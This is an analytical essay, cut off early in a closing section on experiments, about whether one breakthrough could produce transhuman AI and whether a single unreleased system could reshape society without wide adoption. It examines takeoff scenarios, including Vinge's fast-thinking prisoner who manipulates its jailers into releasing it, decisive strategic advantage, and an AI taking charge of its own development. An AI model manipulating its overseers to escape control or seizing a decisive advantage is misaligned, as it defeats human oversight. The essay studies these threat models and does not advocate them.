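# Could one breakthrough produce transhuman AI before any mass market, and what would that mean for takeoff?

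## What exactly is being claimed?

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have long argued about how a system far more capable than any human would come to change the world. Most technologies do so through widespread use. A single telephone is useless, and each new subscriber makes everyone else's more valuable. Ten telephones let 45 different pairs of people talk, and a thousand let 499,500. Cars and refrigerators don't become more useful to their owners as other people buy them, but they too changed society only once a great many people owned one.

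An old argument in AI forecasting is that very advanced AI, unlike most technologies, could matter a great deal even if no one ever sold it. Someone would find the right method and build one working system, which could do a great deal of research, planning or strategy by itself. The system would be more like a machine that breaks an enemy's cipher than like the telephone, because a codebreaking machine needs no customers and its owner has good reason to keep it secret.

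The argument contains two claims, and they need separate evidence.

Claim A, the breakthrough claim, is that a single breakthrough could produce transhuman-level AI. It concerns how capability arrives.

Claim B, the single-system claim, is that one such system could change society profoundly without mass-market deployment. It concerns how a capability, once it exists, produces effects.

Either claim could be true without the other. A laboratory's new method could produce a system that outthinks every scientist alive and designs a vaccine within an hour, while trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval still take as long as they always did. The breakthrough claim would then hold, but the single-system claim would fail, at least for a while. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI's rise will be abrupt, grants something like this for weaker systems. In the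 written debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he says that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. He expects this to hold until some AI is capable enough to get around the bureaucracy, so in his view the single-system claim becomes true only above a threshold of ability.

Now suppose nobody has a breakthrough. Several companies' systems improve a little every few months until one of them passes the best human researchers. Its developer keeps it in-house and uses it to design weapons, trade, or build better AI. The unreleased system changes the world, even though no single step toward it was remarkable.

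### The terms

Transhuman-level AI is an AI system clearly better than the best humans at most intellectual work, including research and planning. The term comes from the older literature. "Superintelligence" is the usual word now, but it covers a wide range of ability. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's strong version as an intellect vastly greater than all of present humanity's combined. "Top human-expert dominating AI" is closer in meaning to transhuman-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses it for AI that matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a less capable system, with roughly human ability across a wide range of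 work.

A breakthrough is a single new idea, method or training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data) that raises capability far more than a typical advance does. Even a modest idea can qualify if its effect is large enough. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he says added very little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in how well machines played Go.

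Mass-market deployment is the release of a system to the general public or to businesses at large. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own system for real work, whether or not outsiders can use it. Diffusion is the slower process that normally follows a release, in which people and organisations adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it. In American manufacturing, for example, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity.

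Sarma and colleagues divide the process from invention to social change into three stages. First, the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Next, it becomes part of widely used products or workflows. Finally, its effects begin to show in productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. The single-system claim is that a capability can go from the first stage to the third, skipping the second. The scheme lacks a separate stage for internal deployment, which is a gap, because a system that one company uses extensively for its own work is past the first stage but hasn't reached the second.

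Forecasts can place AI capability and adoption decades apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which requires adoption as well as capability, the median date for the same odds was 2116. Wording probably explains some of that 69-year gap, since Sarma and colleagues note that rephrasing a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Forecasts of AGI have also moved much earlier since the survey. Still, a researcher who expects the capability soon and an economist who expects the upheaval late may not disagree, because they are predicting different events.

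Takeoff can refer to a change in AI's capability or in its effect on the world. Bostrom defines it by capability, as the passage from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. He calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The forecasting group AI Impacts instead describes takeoff as AI's passage from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. The two periods may nearly coincide if the single-system claim is true, but many years of adoption could separate them if it is false.

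### Jumps, steep climbs and early dates

"Sudden" needs a measure. The usual one comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. A discontinuity has occurred when one advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the past trend would have led people to expect, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain:

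size in years = (value reached − value the old trend predicts) ÷ (old rate of progress per year)

If a measure rises 5 points a year and a new system lands 50 points above the trend line, the measure has jumped ten years. The same logic applies when progress multiplies instead of adding. If a quantity doubles every year and a new system lands at 32 times the trend, the quantity has jumped five years, because five doublings make 32. AI Impacts gives the example of chess program ratings, which in 2007 jumped by slightly more than five years' worth of progress. It considers jumps of more than about ten years rare in the history of technology.

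This yardstick does not count first appearances. The number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production. Against a history of zeros, that is infinitely many years of progress in a day, which is uninformative. For the same reason, the first transhuman-level AI is not by itself a discontinuity. Identifying one requires a measure with a history, such as performance on research tasks or profit from a given outlay, and evidence that it jumped.

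The measure also depends on the field's earlier pace. A 50-point gain is ten years of progress in a field that moves 5 points a year, but only one year in a field that moves 50. An advance with enormous consequences can therefore barely count as a discontinuity if the field was already moving fast. Forecasters also have to choose which past period to extrapolate from. Barnett observes that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the 1700s would have missed the industrial revolution.

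We can use this measure to distinguish a sudden jump from a fast but smooth rise, and both from an early date. Suppose an index of AI ability stands at 20 today, and transhuman level is 100. In one world, the index gains 5 points a year and reaches 70 in year ten, when a breakthrough suddenly lifts it to 120. That is a ten-year discontinuity, because the 50-point jump equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In another world, the index grows by 40% a year: 28, 39, 55, 77, and then 108 in year five. This world never departs from its trend, yet it has transhuman AI five years earlier than the first, and its last yearly step of about 31 points would hardly feel gradual to the people living there.

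The field's vocabulary has made this harder to see. Forecasters called the smooth path "slow takeoff", and many listeners took "slow" to mean "a long time from now". The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the term for this reason. It argues that the smooth path would, if anything, reach transhuman AI sooner, because people on that path use each generation of AI to help build the next, whereas a sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody applied AI seriously to AI development until near the end.

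A short takeoff can also come late, and progress can be smooth throughout. One commenter on the post imagines that superintelligence needs 10^34 computing operations to train, and that the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10^33. Both figures are so large that the systems might be decades away. But the second figure is about a third of the first, so if developers' computing budgets grow a little more than threefold a year, the two systems arrive one year apart.

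AI Impacts suggests that for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody else can contest it, arguably requires a large discontinuity. If so, the most dramatic version of the single-system claim would depend on the breakthrough claim, and the two would be less independent than they look. The 40%-a-year world makes that doubtful, because steep growth can produce some of the advantage that people usually attribute to jumps. A developer one year ahead of its rivals there has a system at 108 while theirs are at 77, without anyone having broken the trend. In a world that gains 5 points a year, the same one-year lead is worth only 5 points.

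### Before the first powerful system, and after it

Discussions of "hard takeoff" often conflate what happens before the first very capable AI with what happens afterwards. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) gives the two ideas separate names. Sudden emergence, as Issawiki's page of that name summarizes it, is the hypothesis that AI development will consist of mostly inconsequential systems and then a sudden jump to extremely capable or transformative ones, which would be a discontinuity *to* AGI. Explosive aftermath, a discontinuity *from* AGI, is the hypothesis that once the first highly capable system exists, AI will improve extremely rapidly to superintelligence.

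The breakthrough claim covers two routes to transhuman AI. The more obvious one is sudden emergence, in which AI goes from weak to transhuman in about a month. In the second, a breakthrough might yield a system only about as good as a competent human researcher, but explosive progress afterwards could take that system, or its successors, past all humans within months. The most likely cause of such progress is a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms used to make AI, and the improved AI does so faster, on a fixed stock of chips. AI Impacts point out that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little quicker than the one before, though it might look much like one from the outside.

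Evidence for one hypothesis is therefore weak evidence for the other. Years of steady progress up to human level would count against sudden emergence but leave the possibility of an explosive aftermath entirely open. The explosive-aftermath hypothesis is only about what AI can do. The single-system claim adds that sudden effects on everyone else would follow even without wide release.

### Takeoff as the economy would show it

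The most widely used test of takeoff speed is based on economic output, so it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2021 debate, proposed it in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent times, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve faster world growth than anyone alive has seen. Barnett adds that the test allows a third outcome, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

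The test is based on Christiano's view that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so slightly worse AI should arrive before incredible AI and transform the economy first. The historical record mostly supports gradual acceleration. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the general form of the test to estimates of world output going far back into prehistory and found only two apparent exceptions, between 10,000 and 4000 BC and between 4000 and 3000 BC. The industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard.

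Even so, the test does not measure smoothness. A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, shows this with a small model. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so world output is the sum of human output, fixed at 1, and AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81, so the total had already grown from 1.01 to 2. Ordinary growth in human output would make up the small shortfall from a full doubling, so this barely counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth of what humans do, and takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25. The total grew by only an eighth in the four years before, so this counts as a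 fast takeoff even though AI output followed a smooth exponential throughout. In the same comment, the writer raises his probability of a fast takeoff on this test from 30% to between 40 and 50%.

The larger difficulty for the single-system claim is that the test measures the economy. World output is the value of what people produce, most of it for sale. A transhuman system could work for a year on the developer's own research, and official statistics would record only the spending on chips and electricity. Yudkowsky expects roughly this pattern. In his debate with Christiano, he predicts that world output will stay on trend until an AI abruptly ends the world, in which case the economic test would give no warning.

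The test can therefore give the same answer for very different histories. If capability climbs smoothly for years while developers hold back their best systems, output could stay near its trend and then surge. The test would call this a "fast takeoff", just as it would if a sudden breakthrough had caused the surge. If regulation or a shortage of machinery keeps output from ever doubling in a year, the result would be "no takeoff", even if a single unreleased system had already determined which government or company runs the world.

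For this reason, some forecasters now prefer to time takeoff by what AI can do. A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term* wants to know how long it takes to get from AI that triples the labour going into research and development to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. If that period is short and driven by software improvements alone, the commenter does not expect world economic growth to reach even 25% a year before AI is very superhuman.

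## Why might one system be enough to change the world?

The single-system claim goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine". *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the passage. Such a machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

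Good's conclusion is about the first machine and doesn't depend on anyone building a second or buying one. But Good doesn't explain in the passage how the machine's inventions would leave the laboratory and affect people's lives. Good also thought that someone would probably build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented his own version of the argument, based on speed, at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Vinge argued that a machine that ran such mental trials much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. He thought the start of this change might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would believe they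 were only adjusting settings on a model that had never done anything remarkable.

Vinge illustrated the power of speed with a prisoner locked in a house, whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of their time. Given a few such years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Vinge called a mind like this, human in quality but very fast, weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would also have to be better than a human one. He doubted that speed alone would take a mind very far, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of a dog's life.

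Vinge's essay supports the single-system claim less than its reputation suggests. Two of its four routes to superhuman intelligence would probably involve many people: computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, and very close links between people and computers. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building pure AI, and that the Internet might reach superhuman intelligence before anything else. So he believed one machine could be enough, but he didn't think it was the most likely start.

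### The plan that stopped needing an industry

Yudkowsky wanted to put the argument into practice by building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he guessed that such a program would stall for a while, then rise sharply past human level until it was intelligent enough to create advanced nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule.

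Yudkowsky was also in a hurry because of nanotechnology. In *Major Technologies* (1999), a message to a mailing list, he predicted that its first uses would be entirely destructive, and put humanity's main hope in "a quick kill via AI". In *Re: Singularity?* (August 1999), he told someone who expected a "sea of turmoil" that it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic", given a planetary computing network, some seed AI code, and an Internet-connected laboratory belonging to the nanotechnology company Zyvex. In *The next 100 months* (1999), he hoped nothing much would happen until July 2007, when an institute would borrow the planet's spare computing power for a day and announce, in deliberately dull language, that it was testing an AI.

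These sketches are close to a pure version of the single-system claim. They include no product or customers, and eight quiet years pass before the end. They don't explain where the seed AI would come from. Yudkowsky's original answer, in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), required a large market. His announcement of the Plan on 1 January 2000 describes using open-source AI "to spark the creation of an AI industry", with 2010 as the target date.

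The Plan argued that a mind is too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build. A team working alone would use up its resources writing and debugging a few simple algorithms. Yudkowsky therefore proposed to give away the core of an AI, as volunteers had given away the Linux operating system, and let businesses and programmers around the world fill in the rest. To give them a reason to use it, he chose programming tools over replacing human experts, which AI companies had promised before and failed to do. By his figures, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so an AI that helped people write and debug software could cover its costs from the beginning. In doing this work, the AI would also practise the programming skill it needed to rewrite itself.

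In the Plan's next stages, copies of the AI on ordinary computers share what they have learned through a worldwide pool. A later version learns to translate and optimise any program, including its own code. A dedicated project then takes the best available version and tries to make it fully self-improving. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 1999), published around the same time, describes similar final years, with a personal AI on every personal computer and programmers openly discussing how to take the last step.

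But the last step involves hardly anyone. When the project's AI shows signs that it can "go all the way", the institute quietly rents the best available supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps a couple of million dollars. The AI improves itself past human level, takes charge of the effort, and uses a small laboratory in the institute's basement to develop nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had earlier meant to run this final program across the Internet, but dropped the idea largely because such a public event would invite protest or regulation. He also considered a stage in which AI spreads through the whole economy, but decided the plan didn't need it.

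In the Plan, wide adoption helps to build the system but plays no part in how the system changes the world. In a note added some time between July 2000 and April 2001, Yudkowsky described much of the document as obsolete and said that "the whole concept of starting an AI industry" might be unnecessary. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He had changed his mind about how the first system would be built, but he had believed all along that one system would be enough once it existed.

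In the note, Yudkowsky attributes the change to a better theory in the second version of his *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which suggested that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought. When he announced that work in May 2000, he declared that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". That is weak support for replacing an industry with a team, since nobody had built anything with the theory, and he kept the industrial strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder. He has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. The target dates of 2005 and 2010 both passed without a seed AI.

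He kept the conclusion, however, and later strengthened it. In December 2004 a contributor to another mailing list tried to estimate what AI would be worth to investors. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2004) that the analysis left out self-improvement. If AI gets better only as fast as people build faster computers, there can be "a nice little decade when AI makes money". If it reaches a threshold at which it can improve itself quickly, that decade never happens. His stronger claim was that a mass market might not have time to form.

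One of his own examples partly undercuts this, because market income comes first and pays for the hardware. An AI earns a billion dollars, and the company's directors spend some of the money on a new supercomputer for it, which sets off the runaway improvement.

### The argument in four premises

None of these writers set the argument out formally, but we can reconstruct it from what they have in common.

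1. A transhuman system changes the world through what it discovers and does, which doesn't depend on how many people own it or use it.
2. The system is software, so its developer can copy it and speed it up at once on computers that already exist.
3. Its results can reach the world through channels that already exist, such as laboratories, markets, contractors and governments.
4. The system can work on its own successors.

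If these are true, the single-system claim follows.

The argument depends on the premise that an AI's usefulness doesn't depend on how many people own one. If an AI were like a telephone, a single copy would be worth little. Research doesn't seem to work that way, since a proof is equally correct whether one person or a thousand own the machine that found it. But the premise covers only the system itself, and what the system produces may still need a mass market. A design for a better battery changes little until factories make the batteries and people buy them, though a method for breaking a cipher matters even if only one person uses it.

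The argument depends on existing channels through which people can test, build and act on a system's discoveries. If nobody does so, even extraordinary discoveries would not change the world.

Copying and speed are easier to replace, because better thinking can make up for less thinking. A single copy working at human speed is like one very able new employee, who would be unlikely to change the world in a month. A mind that is strongly superhuman in Vinge's sense might do it alone. But if a system is clearly better than the best humans, though not vastly better, the argument depends mostly on being able to run a great many copies.

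One system could change the world without improving itself. If the first system is already transhuman and its developer can run it in bulk, it could transform medicine or warfare without ever working on AI. But self-improvement would make the effects larger, and it could let a system that starts out too weak become strong enough. It would also give outsiders less time to react.

Some critics reject the conclusion because they doubt that AI will arrive through a great leap. For example, *How far can AI jump*, written in response to a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, accepts that human-level AI would probably change things a lot. But it doubts that one AI, or one group using it, would take over the world, because there is no reason to expect an unprecedented jump from earlier technology. This is a good objection to the claim that one developer would dominate, because dominance depends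 on how far behind everyone else is. It has less force against the broader claim that an unreleased system could have profound effects. If a company's private system found cures for several major cancers, the cures would work just as well if a rival were three months behind.

### How much work could one system do?

A simple calculation gives the scale:

work in person-years = copies × speed relative to a human × days ÷ 365

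If a developer runs 100,000 copies of a system at ten times human speed for 30 days, the copies do about 82,000 person-years of work (100,000 × 10 × 30 ÷ 365), as much as 82,000 human researchers would do in a year.

If anything, that figure is too low, because people work for about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while software can run day and night. In working hours, the same month equals about 360,000 years of full-time human employment.

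But that total is split among the copies. In 30 days at ten times human speed, each copy gets only 300 days of consecutive thought. If a problem needs two years of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before, no number of extra copies will finish it within the month. Vinge's prisoner, a single mind running a million times faster than a human, also does 82,000 years of thinking in 30 days, but as one continuous line of thought.

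The figure also assumes that parallel work adds up. Copies of one system may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If 100,000 copies achieved only as much as 316 fully independent workers (the square root of 100,000), the month would yield about 260 person-years. The square root is only an illustration, but this one assumption can change the answer by a factor of more than 300.

Finally, the calculation assumes that nothing has to wait for an experiment. A project might take human scientists ten years, with eight spent thinking and two waiting for cells to grow or materials to age. Thinking ten times faster would cut the eight years to about ten months and the whole project to 2.8 years, but even infinitely fast thinking would not cut it below two. Fields such as mathematics, software and codebreaking involve little waiting of this kind, so a transhuman system should have its first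 large effects there.

A developer might not be able to run 100,000 copies. The idea that the first AI would multiply quickly is old. *what is singularity* (2010), a blog post, suggests that the first AI's owners might buy or rent hundreds or thousands of times as much computing power as went into the original. If each copy needed as much as the original, they could run hundreds or thousands of copies, well short of 100,000.

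Training a language model takes far more computing power than running a single copy, so a developer that can train a model can run many copies of it. For each token (a word or piece of a word), training takes roughly three times as much computation as running the finished model. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. Over the next 90 days, the same chips could process about 45 trillion tokens, or 5.8 million a second. If human speed is ten tokens a second, the chips could run about 58,000 copies at ten times human speed. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it, which would lower the number, but a developer with more chips than it used for training could run more copies. On these assumptions, a large developer could plausibly run on the order of 100,000 fast copies, provided that a transhuman system needs no more computing power to run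 than the model in the example.

The current version of the argument relies heavily on numbers like these. The research organisation Forethought borrows the phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In Forethought's *preparing for the intelligence explosion*, a summary of a 2025 paper, such a population of AI researchers drives a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. That would be more than ten times the usual pace, but it would still take years, whereas in the Plan, Yudkowsky allowed a couple of days for the decisive technology.

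### Getting results out of the computer

Yudkowsky's estimate was so short because he thought a transhuman AI could develop full molecular nanotechnology with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He expected this to take two days or so, and two weeks at most. Tiny machines would then copy themselves, spread around the world and disable its nuclear weapons, perhaps a few hours later. He added that he was no expert on nanotechnology and "could be totally off base".

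Yudkowsky's early case for the single-system claim depended on a second technology at least as speculative as the AI itself. The self-copying machines he described did not exist in 2000, and nobody has built them yet. The AI was supposed to invent them. With such machines, it would have built its own factories and needed almost no help from anyone to bring its discoveries into the world.

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that even without advanced nanotechnology, superintelligence might radically change important features of the world in a very short time. Only some of the most extreme possibilities would be ruled out, such as turning the Earth into a giant computer within days. If nanotechnology came without superintelligence, he expected several years to pass before it was used to make most things, because complex machines would be so hard to design.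 In Bostrom's view, a shortage of good designs could hold back even a world with nearly perfect factories, and a transhuman system could supply those designs.

Bostrom's claim about superintelligence alone is weaker than it first appears, however, because he says it holds especially if we count conscious experiences and intelligent processing among the world's important features. By that standard, a data centre containing millions of new minds would make the world radically different even if nothing outside the building had changed. The single-system claim is about effects on society, so the existence of those minds is not enough to support it.

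A system could also act through existing institutions, which is a less exotic route, and most simply through its own operators. Vinge's prisoner has no tools and escapes by giving advice that the jailers choose to follow. A developer's managers, or a government, could likewise carry out the system's plans with the money, staff and legal powers they already had. How much such advice could achieve depends on its subject. Forethought expects AI researchers to produce new drugs and bioweapons, automated companies and militaries, and superhuman prediction and persuasion. The drugs would still need trials and factories, and an automated military would need hardware. But one trader could make a fortune from a prediction, or a general could use it to choose the next move, on the day the system made it.

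## Why might the effects still wait for wide adoption?

In 1998 the philosopher Max More replied to Vinge that even a superintelligence could not change the world single-handedly. He argued that a mind far beyond any human's, even if it appeared overnight, would need money, equipment, and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change anything outside its own computer. Their usual pace would slow it down a great deal, and it would speed them up only a little. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and wrote that "even if superintelligence appears discontinuously, the effects on the world will be continuous."

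He also thought that a few superintelligences would do little for the world economy, whereas millions of fast minds working together could bring swift improvements. Copying weakens this part of the reply, since a developer able to train a large model could probably run tens of thousands of fast copies of it. But the copies would still depend on slower people and institutions. If a laboratory can't open until the city grants it a permit, running 100,000 copies instead of one won't shorten the wait.

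More allowed for exceptions. He thought purely intellectual advances might face fewer limits, and that physical change could come quickly if advanced nanotechnology and robotics already existed when the superintelligence arrived.

### A one-time gain or faster growth?

The economist Robin Hanson, who also replied to Vinge in 1998, argued that a gain in intelligence would raise world output without lastingly speeding up its growth. Cheaper thinking brings a one-time reduction in the cost of some kinds of production, so output rises to a higher level and then grows no faster than before.

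Suppose output is 100 and grows by 3% a year, and cheaper thinking suddenly raises it by 20%. Ten years later, output is 161 instead of 134, still 20% higher. The world has gained about six years of ordinary growth, but its growth rate hasn't changed.

For growth to speed up, each gain in intelligence would have to make the next one easier. Hanson doubted this, because people make the easiest improvements first and leave the harder ones. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers made chip designers far more productive for decades, but chips kept improving at about the same rate because each generation was harder to design.

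Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, worked out what explosive growth would require. His model treats machines, skills and knowledge all as capital, which people can use either to make things to consume or to make more capital:

growth of total output = share of capital used to make more capital × return on that capital

For 1995 he put the share at 34% and the return at 10%. Multiplying them gives 3.4% growth, made up of 2% more consumption per person and 1.4% more people. The split between share and return depends on a rough assumption about how much of an investment's benefit goes to the investor. At a 10% return, growth could not exceed 10% a year even if people used all their capital to make more capital. For output to double every year, the return would have to be about 70%, even if nothing were consumed.

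The return in question is the one on the worst project that investors still fund. An invention that makes a few industries very profitable doesn't raise this return much, because competitors use up the extra profit racing to be first. To raise it more, the invention would have to improve almost every kind of capital, and bottlenecks make that hard. Hanson's example is electricity. Even if generating it cost almost nothing, the economy would change little at first, because consumers pay mostly for transporting it. Similarly, if thinking makes up half the cost of a product, free thinking can at most halve that cost.

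On past trends alone, Hanson expected very fast growth to arrive in roughly a century and a half. He accepted that one technology might bring it sooner if its uses were broad enough, but asked anyone who believed this to explain why in standard economic terms. An AI that could do nearly every kind of work, including physical work, is a much better candidate than cheap electricity, but an AI that could only think would still leave the other half of the cost in place.

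### Why adoption takes so long

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric power made almost no visible difference to productivity for nearly 40 years afterwards. Many factory owners replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, left everything else where it was, and gained very little.

The large gains came when manufacturers redesigned whole factories around the production line, which required new buildings and new ways of controlling the work. Workers had more autonomy, so employers also had to hire and train differently. Firms in many industries had to experiment until they found arrangements that worked, because nobody could have figured these out by studying a motor.

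Computers followed a similar course. More pointed out in 1998 that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had apparently begun to improve only in the previous few years, as companies rebuilt their procedures around them. Hanson blamed part of the delay on the slow and costly training of people who understood both computers and the work that computers were meant to help with.

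Businesses are now adopting AI quickly, though most still don't use it. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, so later figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise on the new question from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026. Large firms use AI much more than smaller ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives figures from October 2026 of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

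The measured effects are much smaller. Tabarrok reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms told the Bureau that AI had not changed their headcount over the previous six months. The rest reported increases and cuts in almost equal numbers.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found a much higher adoption rate, 69% of firms, but it asked different firms a different question. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years.

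This is good evidence that an impressive technology can be on sale for years without changing output much. It is weaker evidence about transhuman AI, because the surveys measure tools that employees use for an hour or two and would hardly capture a system that its developer kept to itself. *ai is not normal technology*, a critique from May 2026, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

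### AI as a normal technology

The critique is aimed at the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is the fullest modern statement of the diffusion view. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will probably transform the economy over decades while people and institutions remain in control of it.

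*AI as Normal Technology* argues mainly by separating AI methods from applications, and applications from adoption. Narayanan gives an example in a set of slides with the same title. Large language models are a method, and a code editor that uses one is an application. People adopt the editor when they start making simple apps with it, and much later they may adapt to a world in which software is extremely personalised. Applications and adoption also depend on each other, because developers learn what to fix by watching people use the product.

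Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods can improve suddenly. They could therefore accept the breakthrough claim in full and still reject the single-system claim, because a better method has no economic effect until someone turns it into a product and people reorganise their work around it.

They give several reasons why this is slow. One is that errors can be harmful and hard to foresee. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that a doctor had already spotted.

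Learning from the real world also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades because developers could move to harder roads only once the cars were safe enough on easier ones. Much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

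Headline adoption figures can hide how slowly people take up a technology. In August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a personal computer cost far more to try, and that AI use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Measured by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than personal computers did.

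In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) sum up their view as the principle that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They believe this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power are outside the system, and a better design can't remove them.

That principle threatens the single-system claim less than it seems to, because a company that uses its unreleased system internally, to trade or to break into computer networks, has still deployed it. To refute the claim, Narayanan and Kapoor would also have to show that a few powerful users can't cause profound effects, and the example of electrification is little evidence of that. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay also explicitly leaves out military AI, partly because so much of it is classified, even though the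 military is one of the first places to look for a single secret system with major effects.

The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting and persuasion are two of the quickest ways a privately held system could affect the outside world. If the predictions are right, both routes are closed, but if either is wrong, the system's owner could gain influence without any customers.

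### Are the bottlenecks fixed?

By late 2026 the same writers were putting more weight on how far AI might transform society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle. Others concentrate on the obstacles and treat today's professions and regulations as permanent. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change.

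Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic answers that the main obstacle is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the obstacle, but go on to ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

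Electrification took 40 years largely because factory owners had to discover the production line by trial and error, so such a long delay may not be inevitable. A transhuman system might design the factory along with the motor, or draft a faster way to run trials. People would still have to approve the plan and carry it out, but they would skip much of the searching.

AI might replace the people whose slow adaptation would otherwise delay its effects. theahura (2026) argues in the blog post *AI is not a normal technology* that the dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. If it can, a company made up entirely of AI systems wouldn't have to wait for employees to change their habits. It would still face delays from outside, because voters, courts and regulators decide what the company may do, and customers decide whether to buy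 from it.

### Waiting for experiments

Experiments may add to the delay caused by slow adoption. Even if every institution cooperated, a system might have to wait for experimental results before there was anything to adopt.

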